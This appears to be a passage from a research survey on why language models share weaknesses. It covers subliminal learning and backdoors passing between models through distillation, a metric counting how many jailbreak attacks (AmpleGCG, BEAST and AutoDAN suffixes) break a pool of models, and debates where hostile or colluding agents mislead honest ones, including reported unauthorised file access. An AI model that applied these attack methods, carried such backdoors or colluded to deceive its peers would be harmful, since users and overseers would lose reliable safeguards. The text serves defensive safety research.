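Overlapping training data is an obvious explanation for shared weaknesses, since developers collect much of the same public text and code. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62 percent of the programs had vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same errors. The models had more in common than their data, though, so the analysis can't show how much of the similarity came from the data. Attackers can also exploit the overlap. Ghanem cites evidence that poisoning web-scale training data is practical at modest cost, and one poisoned page could end up in several companies' datasets.

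Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, models that shared an architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, and models from the same company about 7 points more often. Models with the same architecture are often derived from the same parent model, so the 8-point figure may partly reflect inherited weights. Together, all the features the study considered explained only about a third of the variation in agreement between pairs of models. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be different enough to increase diversity.

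They also found that the tendency for more capable models to make more similar mistakes was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. This suggests that post-training is another way models come to share weaknesses, although the comparison can't show which part of post-training is responsible.

Agents that start out different can also become alike by communicating. Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart, but agents in a system read one another's messages. In Wang and Mannby's simulation, five different models repeated a misled worker's false report almost every time. Weaker influence can also make shared failures more common. Suppose two agents each fall for 20 percent of attacks independently, so that 4 percent of attacks fool both. If one adopts the other's answer half the time, each still falls for 20 percent, but 12 percent of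 attacks now fool both.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on another's outputs, and the student picks up habits visible in those outputs. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can also pick up traits that are not visible, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, a teacher model instructed to love a certain animal writes sequences of numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. A student trained on the filtered sequences becomes more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

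Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to preferences for politicians and to data made of chess moves. One student trained on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for Trump named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on ordinary sequences. A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones did barely better than chance, so inspecting the data would probably not have revealed the trait.

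Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the two came from different base models. This is probably because two copies of one network encode information in the same way, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it toward the teacher's other traits. Subliminal learning could therefore make fine-tuned versions of one open model more alike, but it is a poor explanation for agreement between models that different companies trained from scratch.

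Subliminal learning may be fragile even among closely related models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. When they trained the whole model instead, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the size of the add-on and on the system prompt. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 percent when it had none. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent.

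Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Mistral's Ministral 8B and suggest that something about the model may protect it. However, they used only one size of add-on, and Nief and colleagues found that the best size varies from trait to trait. The result might therefore reflect the training settings more than the model.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) can pass between models in the same way as a harmless preference for wolves. In one test, a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions, and a student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. A developer who filters a backdoored teacher's outputs for suspicious content may still pass the backdoor on to several students.

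### When hardening makes models alike

Separately built models could end up with the same weaknesses if their developers use the same data for safety training. The models will learn to resist the known attacks in that data, and the attacks that still work will tend to be ones the data left out. Shared test suites could have the same effect, because developers fix the failures that the tests reveal. Ghanem lists shared safety-training data and evaluation suites among the things that can give models "common refusal and hardening habits".

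Suppose 40 out of 100 attacks work against each of two unrelated models, and 16 work against both, as we would expect if their failures were independent. After both models are trained on the same safety data, only 10 attacks work against each, but 8 work against both. The attack success rate against each model has fallen by three quarters, while the number of attacks that work against both has fallen by only half. The pair is safer than before, but if the remaining failures were independent, only about one attack would work against both.

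Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap as the ratio of observed joint failures to the number expected if the models failed independently. In the example, the ratio rises from 1 to 8. Ghanem reports no measurements of this ratio, and Goel and colleagues' result for instruction-tuned models doesn't separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of post-training. A direct test would run the same attacks on two models before and after shared safety training, and compare the results with those from a pair trained on different safety data.

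Related evidence suggests that seemingly different safeguards may share a weakness. Goel and colleagues cite a finding that unlearning, a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model, is functionally similar to training the model to refuse, although its developers had proposed it as a complementary safeguard.

Identical instructions can also leave models with a common gap. Malla and Siby's shared safety rules failed to remove the weakness to fake sign-in pages from any of the four models, though the rules didn't create it.

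### How much of the agreement comes from hard questions

Models can also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. For example, suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 easy and 50 hard. Both always answer the easy ones correctly, and each has a 40 percent chance of missing any given hard one, independently of the other. Each model then misses 20 questions on average. Multiplying the average error rates gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 shared errors, but the expected number is 50 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8.

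CAPA would rate these models as similar. They agree on 76 percent of the questions, compared with an expected 68 percent, which gives a score of (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Yet neither model's answer to a given question depends on the other's, and the models need not share any training data.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) build a broader objection on this point in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that researchers can judge whether models agree too much only by choosing a baseline for how much independent models would agree, and that this choice can decide the result. To show this, they reanalysed the HELM and Hugging Face data with a statistical model from educational testing, in which language model j gets item i right with probability Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ). Here Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, θⱼ is the language model's ability, dᵢ sets the item's difficulty, and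 aᵢ sets how strongly ability matters for that item.

Without the difficulty term, the models' errors looked strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. Adding it shrank the correlations substantially and changed some from strongly positive to slightly negative. But Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can attribute any pattern of agreement to hidden features of the questions, so finding no leftover correlation doesn't establish that the models are independent.

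The estimates also depend on which models are tested. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations between them were little more than noise. Without other models for comparison, a question that all of OpenAI's models miss looks like a hard question. As the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer such questions, the correlations among OpenAI's models reappeared. The method is therefore least able to detect a monoculture when nearly all the models in the data belong to it.

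Jo and colleagues consider the HELM data too uniform to settle whether the models are independent. The Hugging Face models are more varied and fall into two clusters, which seem to follow developer and model family more than skill in particular subjects. The researchers take this as evidence of some monoculture. They recommend that analysts justify their baseline in advance and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices.

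For a defender, the cause of a shared failure matters less than its frequency. If the 100 questions in the example were attacks, 8 would fool both models whatever the reason, and a system that required the two to agree would fail on them. The cause becomes important when the defender wants to replace one of the models. A different model probably won't help against an attack that is hard for every model to resist, but it may help if the attack exploits something the current two inherited from a common parent.

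Comparing many pairs of models on the same questions avoids part of the baseline problem, because every pair faces the same difficulty. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this with 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They looked at how the models wrote replies to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts and tried to predict which pairs would share wrong answers.

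Tieman and Markou used file compression to measure the distance between two replies. A compressor can store two texts with a similar structure in little more space than one of them alone. For texts x and y, the distance is (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}, where C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined together. Two replies that compress to 400 bytes each and 600 bytes together have a distance of 200/400 = 0.5. Tieman and Markou also repeated the calculation with the bytes in each reply scrambled, which let them remove the part of the distance due only to length and character frequency.

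Pairs of models whose writing differed more in this sense gave the same wrong answers less often on all ten benchmark families. The relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their replies were in meaning. The compressor measures patterns in text, not how a model produced them. But the measure needs no correct answers and no access to a model's internals, so a developer could use it to choose which models to test further. Similarity in meaning was a poor substitute, because differences in meaning no longer predicted fewer shared errors once Tieman and Markou controlled for their own measure.

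### From shared errors to shared vulnerability

These measurements all cover ordinary mistakes, on questions and test cases that nobody designed as attacks. Attacks may follow the same pattern, because if two models have learned the same misleading rule, an attacker who discovers it can exploit both. Ghanem also lists transferable attacks among the consequences of a shared model lineage.

Goel and colleagues' trend would suggest that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol make similar mistakes, since both are highly capable. Yet Opus 5 resisted most of Wang and Mannby's forged correction notices, while GPT-5.6-sol resisted hardly any. Once the forger removed the clues to the forgery, the two models failed alike. How similar their weaknesses appear can therefore depend on the details of the attack, which a single benchmark correlation can't capture.

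A benchmark also weights every question equally, while an attacker can use one successful input repeatedly. Even if two models fail independently and only one attack in 100 fools both, once an attacker finds it, they can defeat both models every time.

In the missile programs, the 419 cases behind most of the shared failures make up about 0.04 percent of the random inputs, so an ordinary user would rarely encounter one. An attacker who knew about the circle mistake could produce such cases at will, and they would make 18 of the 48 programs fail if the account above is right. So although a high error correlation is a good reason to suspect that two models share weaknesses, a low one is weak evidence that they don't.

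## Counting the attacks needed to break a whole pool of models

An attacker who wants to break most of the models on the market needs to know how many different attacks that would take. Instead of this number, testers usually report the attack success rate, which describes one model at a time, and the transfer rate, which is the share of successful attacks on one model that also work on another. Two pools can have identical success and transfer rates but take very different numbers of attacks to break.

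### Two pools with the same rates

Suppose a tester runs the same 25 attacks on two pools of six models. In the first pool, one attack breaks all six models, and the other 24 break one model each, four attacks per model. In the second pool, 15 attacks each break a different pair of models, and the other ten break nothing.

Five of the 25 attacks succeed against each model in both pools, so every attack success rate is 20 percent. Any two models in the same pool share exactly one successful attack, so the transfer rate is also 20 percent for every pair. Independent failures would also produce one shared attack per pair on average (25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1). Testing models singly or in pairs therefore can't distinguish the pools. But one attack is enough to break every model in the first pool, while the second requires three, such as the ones that break models 1 and 2, models 3 and 4, and models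 5 and 6.

The tester could also count how many models the best single attack breaks, which is six in the first pool and two in the second. But that count doesn't measure how many more attacks it would take to break the rest. If the best attack breaks three models out of six, a second attack might break the other three, or each might need a separate attack.

### Defining systemic adversarial robustness

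In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) proposed systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool, divided by the number of models in the pool. A low SAR means that a few attacks are enough.

The formal definition starts with one input x, such as a harmful request, and a set Tₓ of altered versions that the attacker may use. For a pool of M models, C(x′) is the set of models that give an unsafe output on the altered version x′. Then

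SAR at coverage 1 − δ = (1/M) × min { |V| : V ⊆ Tₓ and |⋃ C(x′)| ≥ (1 − δ)M },

where V is a collection of altered versions, |V| is the number of versions in it, and the union runs over every x′ in V. The coverage level 1 − δ is the share of the pool that the attacker must break, so δ is the share that may survive. If no collection reaches the required coverage, SAR is 1 by definition. The researchers calculate SAR for each input separately and then average.

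For the two example pools, the 25 attacks serve as the allowed set.

| Models to break | Attacks, first pool | SAR, first pool | Attacks, second pool | SAR, second pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 (δ = 2/3) | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 4 of 6 (δ = 1/3) | 1 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 6 of 6 (δ = 0) | 1 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.50 |

The pools look the same when the attacker needs to break only two models, so it helps to calculate SAR at several coverage levels. SAR also depends on the size of the pool. Adding an exact copy of every model to the second pool would halve its SAR to 0.25, although three attacks would still break every model. Comparisons are therefore clearest between pools of the same size.

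### Estimating the number of attacks

Finding the smallest collection of attacks is a form of the set cover problem, in which the goal is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are models, and each set contains the models that one attack breaks. When δ is above zero, the attacks need to cover only some of the models, so the problem becomes partial set cover. Both versions are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

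With six models, the counting itself would be easy, because there are only 63 possible sets of broken models. The hard part is finding the attacks. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a tester learns which models an input breaks only by running it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search for one attack at a time:

1. Calculate the target τ = ⌈(1 − δ)M⌉, the number of models to break, rounded up. Mark every model as unbroken.
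2. Run a joint attack, which searches for one input that breaks as many unbroken models as possible.
3. If the input breaks any of them, keep it and cross those models off.
4. If it breaks none, attack one unbroken model on its own. If that works, keep the input and cross off every unbroken model it breaks. Otherwise, set that model aside.
5. Repeat from step 2 until τ models are broken or there are none left to attack.

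The number of inputs kept is k̂, and the estimated SAR is k̂/M, or 1 if the search misses its target.

This method is greedy because it always seeks the largest immediate gain, which can require extra attacks later. Suppose that, in a pool of six models, one attack breaks models 1, 2 and 3, another breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The first two are enough to break the pool. The greedy method starts with the third because it breaks four models, and then needs the other two to break models 3 and 6.

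Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this waste:

k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ/α)k*.

Here k* is the true smallest number of attacks, ln is the natural logarithm, and α measures the quality of the joint attack. An α of 0.5 means each joint attack breaks at least half as many unbroken models as the best possible input would. The theorem assumes that some collection of allowed inputs can reach the target.

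The logarithm appears because each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the number of models still needed. The best k* attacks would together break enough models, so at least one of them must break at least 1/k* of the number still needed. The joint attack achieves at least α times that, so each step multiplies the number still needed by at most 1 − α/k*. After about (k*/α) ln τ steps, that number drops below one, so the search is done.

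If two attacks are enough to break all six models in a pool, a perfect joint attack (α = 1) gives a limit of (1 + 1.79) × 2 = 5.6, so the search keeps at most five inputs. With an α of 0.5, the limit is about nine, which is no help because the search never keeps more inputs than there are models.

The guarantee also does not cover the larger source of error, which is failing to find good attacks, because nobody can observe α. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that no efficient attack can be guaranteed an α above zero in general, even against one model, unless it also solves an NP-hard problem in checking neural networks. The theorem, which they call "a decomposition rather than a certificate", limits only the error from choosing attacks greedily. The estimate is an upper bound, so a better attacker might need fewer attacks.

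### Image classifiers with a common teacher

The first experiments used three pools of 20 small networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In the low-diversity pool, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. In the medium-diversity pool, they also differed in training data and methods, and in the high-diversity pool, they differed in architecture as well. A network counted as broken if the attack changed its answer. The joint attack adjusted the pixels of an image, within a set limit, to increase the average error of the unbroken networks.

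The high-diversity pool had a clearly higher SAR than the others when the limit was 5 percent of the brightness range, and it stayed ahead as the limit rose. But diversity may not explain the whole gap, because this pool contained 16 convolutional networks, a design suited to images, and the other two contained none. Convolutional networks might be harder to fool with these attacks. A pool of 20 near-identical convolutional networks would have been a useful comparison.

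In the second experiment, a larger network labelled 240,000 new images of digits, and the high-diversity networks trained on those labels. The pool's SAR at 85 percent coverage fell substantially, while the average attack success rate against individual networks barely changed. Since the networks were about as strong as before, their flaws had probably become more alike.

It is less clear that the teacher caused this. The teacher classified 99.5 percent of the MNIST test images correctly, so its labels were probably almost the same as the correct ones. The students' new common factor may mostly have been the images. Training another group on the same images with correct labels would separate the two explanations.

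### Language models before and after distillation

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then compared pools of language models before and after training on the outputs of a common teacher. One pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. Both were trained first on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on those from Claude Opus.

The main attack adds a string of text to the end of a harmful request. A model called AmpleGCG generates the first strings. A search method called BEAST then extends them, keeping the strings that make the unbroken models most likely to begin a compliant answer. A separate model judges whether each response is harmful. The table gives the mean number of attacks needed across 100 harmful requests, which is the published SAR multiplied by the number of models.

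| Pool and coverage | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1, then Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all 6 | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models, 5 of 6 | 2.310 | 2.178 | 1.248 |
| Six models, 3 of 6 | 1.218 | 1.212 | 1.008 |
| Eight models, all 8 | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models, 6 of 8 | 3.504 | 2.424 | 2.232 |
| Eight models, 4 of 8 | 2.040 | 1.488 | 1.400 |

At full coverage, the DeepSeek-R1 stage lowered the number of attacks needed by 6 percent in the six-model pool and 25 percent in the eight-model pool. The Opus stage lowered it by a further 44 percent and 6 percent, respectively. Because Opus always came second, these figures can't show which teacher does more harm. The smallest changes could also be due to chance, as the published table gives no margins of error.

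Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also tracked ten smaller models, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, during training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. SAR at 85 percent coverage fell by 15.0 percent, while individual robustness (one minus the attack success rate) fell by 5.3 percent and began to fall later. The researchers conclude that SAR is the more sensitive sign of risk to a pool.

That doesn't necessarily mean the models' flaws became more alike, because small changes in individual strength add up over several attacks. Suppose each attack breaks each model 20 percent of the time, independently. After n attacks, a share 0.8ⁿ of the models is still unbroken, so it takes about 8.5 attacks to break 85 percent of them. If individual robustness falls by 5.3 percent, from 0.80 to 0.758, it takes about 6.8 attacks, or 20 percent fewer, even though the failures overlap no more than before. The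 comparison is rough, because the real attacks were optimised rather than random, but it shows that SAR can fall by 15 percent without any new shared flaws. The digit experiment is better evidence about shared flaws, because individual strength hardly changed.

The paper is also inconsistent about the second teacher. It is Claude Opus 4.6 in the abstract, main experiments and results table, but Opus 4.5 in the introduction and most of the appendix. Those latter sections also describe models that other people had already trained on outputs attributed to Opus 4.5. In the appendix, the eight-model pool is paired with Opus and the six-model pool with DeepSeek-R1, whereas in the main text the researchers train both pools on each teacher in turn. These may be separate experiments. Until the researchers clarify this, the results are safer to treat as evidence about outputs attributed to a Claude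 Opus model than about a particular version.

### Shared flaws or weaker refusals

Training on a teacher's outputs could lower SAR by giving the students the same flaws, or by making each student easier to break. Fine-tuning often makes models easier to break, even when the training data is harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models, many of which had become less likely to refuse harmful requests. One version of Ministral 8B complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests. All 138 models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally, including those that refused less often.

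*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that even training student models on a teacher's refusals made them easier to jailbreak, meaning easier to trick into answering requests they should refuse. Removing borderline refusals from the training data helped considerably. Distillation doesn't always make models more harmful, though. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that, in Chinese-language tests, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer harmful responses than their parents, although they were slightly worse at identifying risky content.

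Weaker refusals are a particular concern because of the scoring rule. Suppose that, for one request, a single attack breaks seven models in a pool of eight and the eighth resists everything. SAR at full coverage is then 1, as if the attacker needed eight attacks. If fine-tuning weakens the eighth model so that a different attack breaks it, two attacks break the pool and SAR drops to 0.25, even though the eighth model still shares no flaw with the others. Each such request lowers the count by six, from eight to two. About 22 of them among the 100 requests would account for the eight-model pool's whole drop from 5.408 to 4.072.

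The captions describe some results as "singleton-completed", which may mean that the researchers instead added one attack for each unbroken model. The example would then score 0.25 both before and after fine-tuning. But models that answer the plain harmful request count as broken without any attack, so increased compliance could still lower SAR. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say they control for these models, but their results table gives no separate figures without them.

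Weaker refusals are a less likely explanation for the first stage in the six-model pool, because the appendix lists the parents as base models without safety training. A base model may fail to give a harmful answer only because it continues the text instead of answering. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs could make it more useful to everyone, including attackers. Low vulnerability before that training needn't mean that the model was safe, as with the desktop agents that were too incompetent to complete harmful tasks.

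The paper reports no control group trained on different teachers. A good control would fine-tune the same six parents with a different teacher for each, keeping the prompts and amount of training the same. If SAR fell as much as it did with one teacher, the shared teacher would not be the cause. Another control, with each parent trained on its own outputs, would show how much damage comes from fine-tuning alone.

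An earlier experiment by Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, comes closer to isolating shared flaws. They trained three student models on teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the students' own refusals to preserve their safety training. They then measured how well the jailbreaks that worked on each student worked on its teacher.

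Transfer to the teacher increased in all three pairs. Weaker refusals in the student are a poor explanation, because the teacher never changed. A student that had merely become easier to break would have been vulnerable to more jailbreaks that the teacher could resist, which would tend to lower the transfer rate. The models' internal representations also became more alike. Angell and colleagues compared which prompts each model represented similarly, and in one pair the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

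This is fairly good evidence that distillation can align a student's flaws with its teacher's. It is only indirect evidence about a pool, because the experiment didn't test whether two students of one teacher became more alike. The experiment also had no group that learned from an unrelated teacher.

But shared training doesn't remove every difference between models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training. The models came from 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 datasets. For each pair of models, they compared how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts succeeded.

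| What the two models share besides safety training | Correlation of success rates | Success of one model's best attacks on the other, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| The same pretraining data, different run | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data had almost as much effect on which jailbreaks worked as switching to different data. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67 percent of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27 percent of pairs from different runs on the same data. So models with the same safety training can still have noticeably different weaknesses.

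These differences may matter little to an attacker. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on the first model, and they worked nearly as often on an unrelated model. SAR depends on the most widely effective attacks, so a pool can have a low SAR even when its members' overall patterns of weakness differ. Chang and colleagues didn't calculate SAR, and their largest models had only 1 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

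### How far the count depends on the attack

A fall in k̂ could also mean that the search works better on the trained models, while the true minimum, k*, stays the same. Suppose k* is 2 both before and after training. If the search finds a set of three attacks that breaks the pool before training and a set of two afterwards, k̂ falls from 3 to 2, even though an ideal attacker would have needed only two attacks each time.

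Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report similar trends with other attacks, including AutoDAN, which rewrites the whole request instead of adding a string. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one method. But in the AutoDAN comparison for the Opus models, they selected the worst cases separately for each group, 25 requests for the parents and 22 for the trained models, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the selection.

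The tests also used deterministic decoding, so a model always gave the same answer to the same input. Many deployed models generate text partly at random, so an attacker can retry a failed attack. SAR counts only distinct inputs, so it leaves out these retries.

### From a pool to a working system

SAR suits cases where an attacker wants to break many separate products, each running one model. It is less informative about a single system of several agents. Under the "any one" rule, breaking one agent is enough, so the pool's SAR at higher coverage doesn't matter. Under the "all" rule, if every agent receives the same input, no single input can break the system, whether the pool takes two attacks to break or six.

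The count also treats each model as if it worked alone. When an orchestrator relies on a sub-agent's report, one attack may compromise the system even if its models have a high SAR. Communication between agents could instead help if an agent that resisted the attack persuades the others that they are wrong.

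## What a different model adds to a group that discusses its answers

An agent that resists an attack can protect the others only if its answers influence theirs, which multi-agent debate allows. In the usual version, several models first answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and keeps or changes its own answer, and the group repeats this for a few rounds. A majority vote or another model decides the final answer.

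Agents in a debate all work on the original question, so they can check one another's claims, unlike an orchestrator that sees only a summary. But an agent that is willing to change its answer can be persuaded by dishonest peers as well as honest ones. An agent that never changed its answer would be immune to this manipulation, but it would also keep its mistakes when a peer correctly pointed them out.

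*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that when peers all gave the same wrong answer, changes from a right answer to a wrong one became much more common. Peers who all gave the right answer had a smaller effect on changes from wrong to right.

Hostile members can also do harm without persuading anyone. In the *MADBench* debates (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three of five agents colluded on a wrong answer. The final answer went from right to wrong on 28.3 percent of tasks, but only 3.26 percent of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from how the orchestrator combined the answers. Attacks using poisoned documents succeeded about a quarter less often against debate than against a single agent, but in most tests debate made unauthorised file reads and writes more common.

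### Replacing one member of the group

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) compared three panels of three agents to measure correction and manipulation separately. In the first panel, every agent ran the same model. In the second, an honest agent running a different model replaced one of them. In the third, the replacement was hostile, prompted to defend a particular wrong answer. Each debate had five rounds, including the first, in which the agents answered independently.

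The researchers tracked the defenders, the original agents that remained. Their main measure is the harmful-revision rate, the share of defenders' answer changes after the first exchange that end in a wrong answer. The honest bonus is how much an honest replacement lowers this rate, and the adversarial penalty is how much a hostile one raises it. The replacement cost is the sum of the two, which represents what the group loses when a trusted newcomer turns out to be hostile.

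The table gives the harmful-revision rates in percent and the differences in percentage points. The first two settings use difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, with gpt-oss-120b as the newcomer. The last uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, with Gemma-2B as the newcomer.

| Defenders | Same model | Honest newcomer | Hostile newcomer | Bonus | Penalty | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
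| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.1 | 35.2 | 90.0 | 53.9 | 0.9 | 54.8 |
| gpt-4.1 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 75.7 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
| Llama-1B | 84.0 | 74.9 | 86.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 | 11.9 |

When the Llama-3.1-70B agents discussed answers only with each other, they changed an answer just 12.3 percent of the time, nearly always to a wrong one. Having an honest gpt-oss in the group raised that rate to 42.2 percent, and most of the changes were corrections.

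The penalties look tiny partly because of how they are measured. The harmful-revision rate is the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer, so it doesn't reflect how often agents change their answers. A hostile gpt-oss made the Llama agents change theirs 44.2 percent of the time. Changes to a wrong answer therefore rose from 11.0 to 39.8 percent of all opportunities, although their share of changes hardly moved. The measure also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as harmful, even though it doesn't make the agent less accurate.

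### How likely a newcomer must be to turn hostile

A developer who adds a model rarely knows for certain that it is safe. If the newcomer is hostile with probability q, the expected harmful-revision rate is (1 − q) times the rate with an honest newcomer plus q times the rate with a hostile one. Adding the newcomer lowers the rate as long as the expected bonus, (1 − q) × bonus, exceeds the expected penalty, q × penalty. The two are equal at

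q* = bonus / (bonus + penalty).

For the Llama-3.1-70B agents, q* is 53.9 / 54.8, or about 0.98, so on this measure adding gpt-oss is worthwhile unless it is almost certainly hostile. The value of q* is about 0.88 for gpt-4.1 and 0.76 for the small models.

These thresholds depend heavily on what counts as harm. Nilayam and colleagues also reported the defenders' final-round accuracy, and the same formula gives very different results when the bonus and penalty are measured by that accuracy.

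| Defenders | Final accuracy, same model (%) | With honest newcomer (%) | With hostile newcomer (%) | q* from harmful revisions | q* from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.8 | 71.1 | 21.8 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| gpt-4.1 | 74.8 | 81.4 | 74.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Llama-1B | 40.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

The panels' starting accuracies differed by up to 0.7 points. Correcting for this lowers the gpt-4.1 figure to 0.87 and changes the others by at most 0.06. So for the small models, adding a model with a 50% chance of being hostile would be worthwhile by one measure but not the other.

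The formula also gives a new error the same weight as a correction. If an error does r times as much harm as a correction does good, the penalty has to be multiplied by r. With r = 5, the accuracy threshold for the Llama-3.1-70B agents drops from 0.59 to 0.23.

A better attacker would lower the accuracy threshold further. The hostile agents in this study followed a simple prompt, and their errors were easy to check. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a hostile member was trained to persuade three honest agents, all running Qwen3.5-9B. The honest agents were right 68.9 percent of the time without an attack, 61.0 percent with an untrained hostile member and 25.4 percent with the trained one. If a trained attacker reduced the gpt-4.1 panel's accuracy by the same 43.5 points, the threshold there would fall from 0.96 to 0.13. The tasks and models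 differ, so this only illustrates how sensitive the threshold is to the attacker's skill.

Uniform strength worked well against that attacker. When Ju and colleagues trained every honest agent to keep its original answer under such pressure, accuracy under attack returned to 68.8 percent, while rules that filter or discount suspicious messages restored it to 46.1 percent at best. The training also protected against another team's persuasion attack. But the researchers did not retrain their attacker against the newly trained agents or test groups of different models.

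The break-even calculation also assumes that the newcomer turns hostile by chance, with a fixed probability. But an attacker who can compromise one member will choose the one that does the most damage. After the first exchange, two honest Llama agents were right 40.6 percent of the time when the hostile member was a third Llama, but only 34.2 percent of the time when it was gpt-oss. The newcomer is therefore the better target, and its usefulness may make it more likely to turn hostile. With gpt-4.1 as the defender, the choice of target made almost no difference (74.8 and 75.3 percent).

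### Adding an honest model to a compromised group

Nilayam and colleagues also tested groups with a hostile member, making one of three identical agents hostile and then replacing one of the two honest agents with an honest gpt-oss. For these groups, they added a measure called the flip rate. Among the questions that every honest agent gets right at first, it is the share that at least one of them gets wrong at the end.

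| Setting | Flip rate, all honest (%) | One hostile copy (%) | Hostile copy and honest gpt-oss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH | 13.6 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| gpt-4.1, MATH | 8.7 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| gpt-4.1, SciBench (science problems) | 0.4 | 7.3 | 2.6 |

The flip rate shows damage that the harmful-revision rate does not. A hostile Llama more than doubled the flip rate, but the harmful-revision rate fell only slightly, from 89.1 to 87.2 percent, because nearly all changes had already been harmful.

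With gpt-4.1 on MATH, the hostile copy changed many individual answers but had almost no overall effect. In 78 cases, an honest agent ended up wrong with the hostile copy and right without it, and in another 78 the reverse happened. The hostile copy also stopped some agents from abandoning correct answers.

In all three settings, adding gpt-oss brought the flip rate below that of the group with only the hostile copy. Part of this drop comes from how the researchers count flips. They include gpt-oss among the honest agents in these compromised groups, although the published counts indicate that they left it out of the earlier comparison. Before gpt-oss replaced one of the two honest Llama agents, a flip meant that either Llama went wrong, whereas afterwards it meant that either the remaining Llama or gpt-oss did. Even if gpt-oss never went wrong and didn't help its partner, the flip rate could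 fall by as much as half.

For Llama, the observed 6.1 percent is far below 15.4 percent, which is half of 30.8, so the remaining Llama almost certainly benefited. For gpt-4.1 on MATH, the observed 5.4 percent is above 4.6 percent, which is half of 9.1, so the counting alone could explain the improvement. On SciBench, the observed 2.6 percent is only slightly below half of 7.3. The measure also now covers only questions that gpt-oss got right at first, which may leave out some of the hardest.

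The accuracy figures support the result for Llama. The remaining Llama and gpt-oss were right 76.3 percent of the time on average after the first exchange. The Llama was therefore right at least 52.6 percent of the time, even if gpt-oss answered every question correctly, compared with 40.6 percent for the two honest Llamas before gpt-oss replaced one of them. If gpt-oss scored its usual 80 percent or so, the Llama scored about 73 percent.

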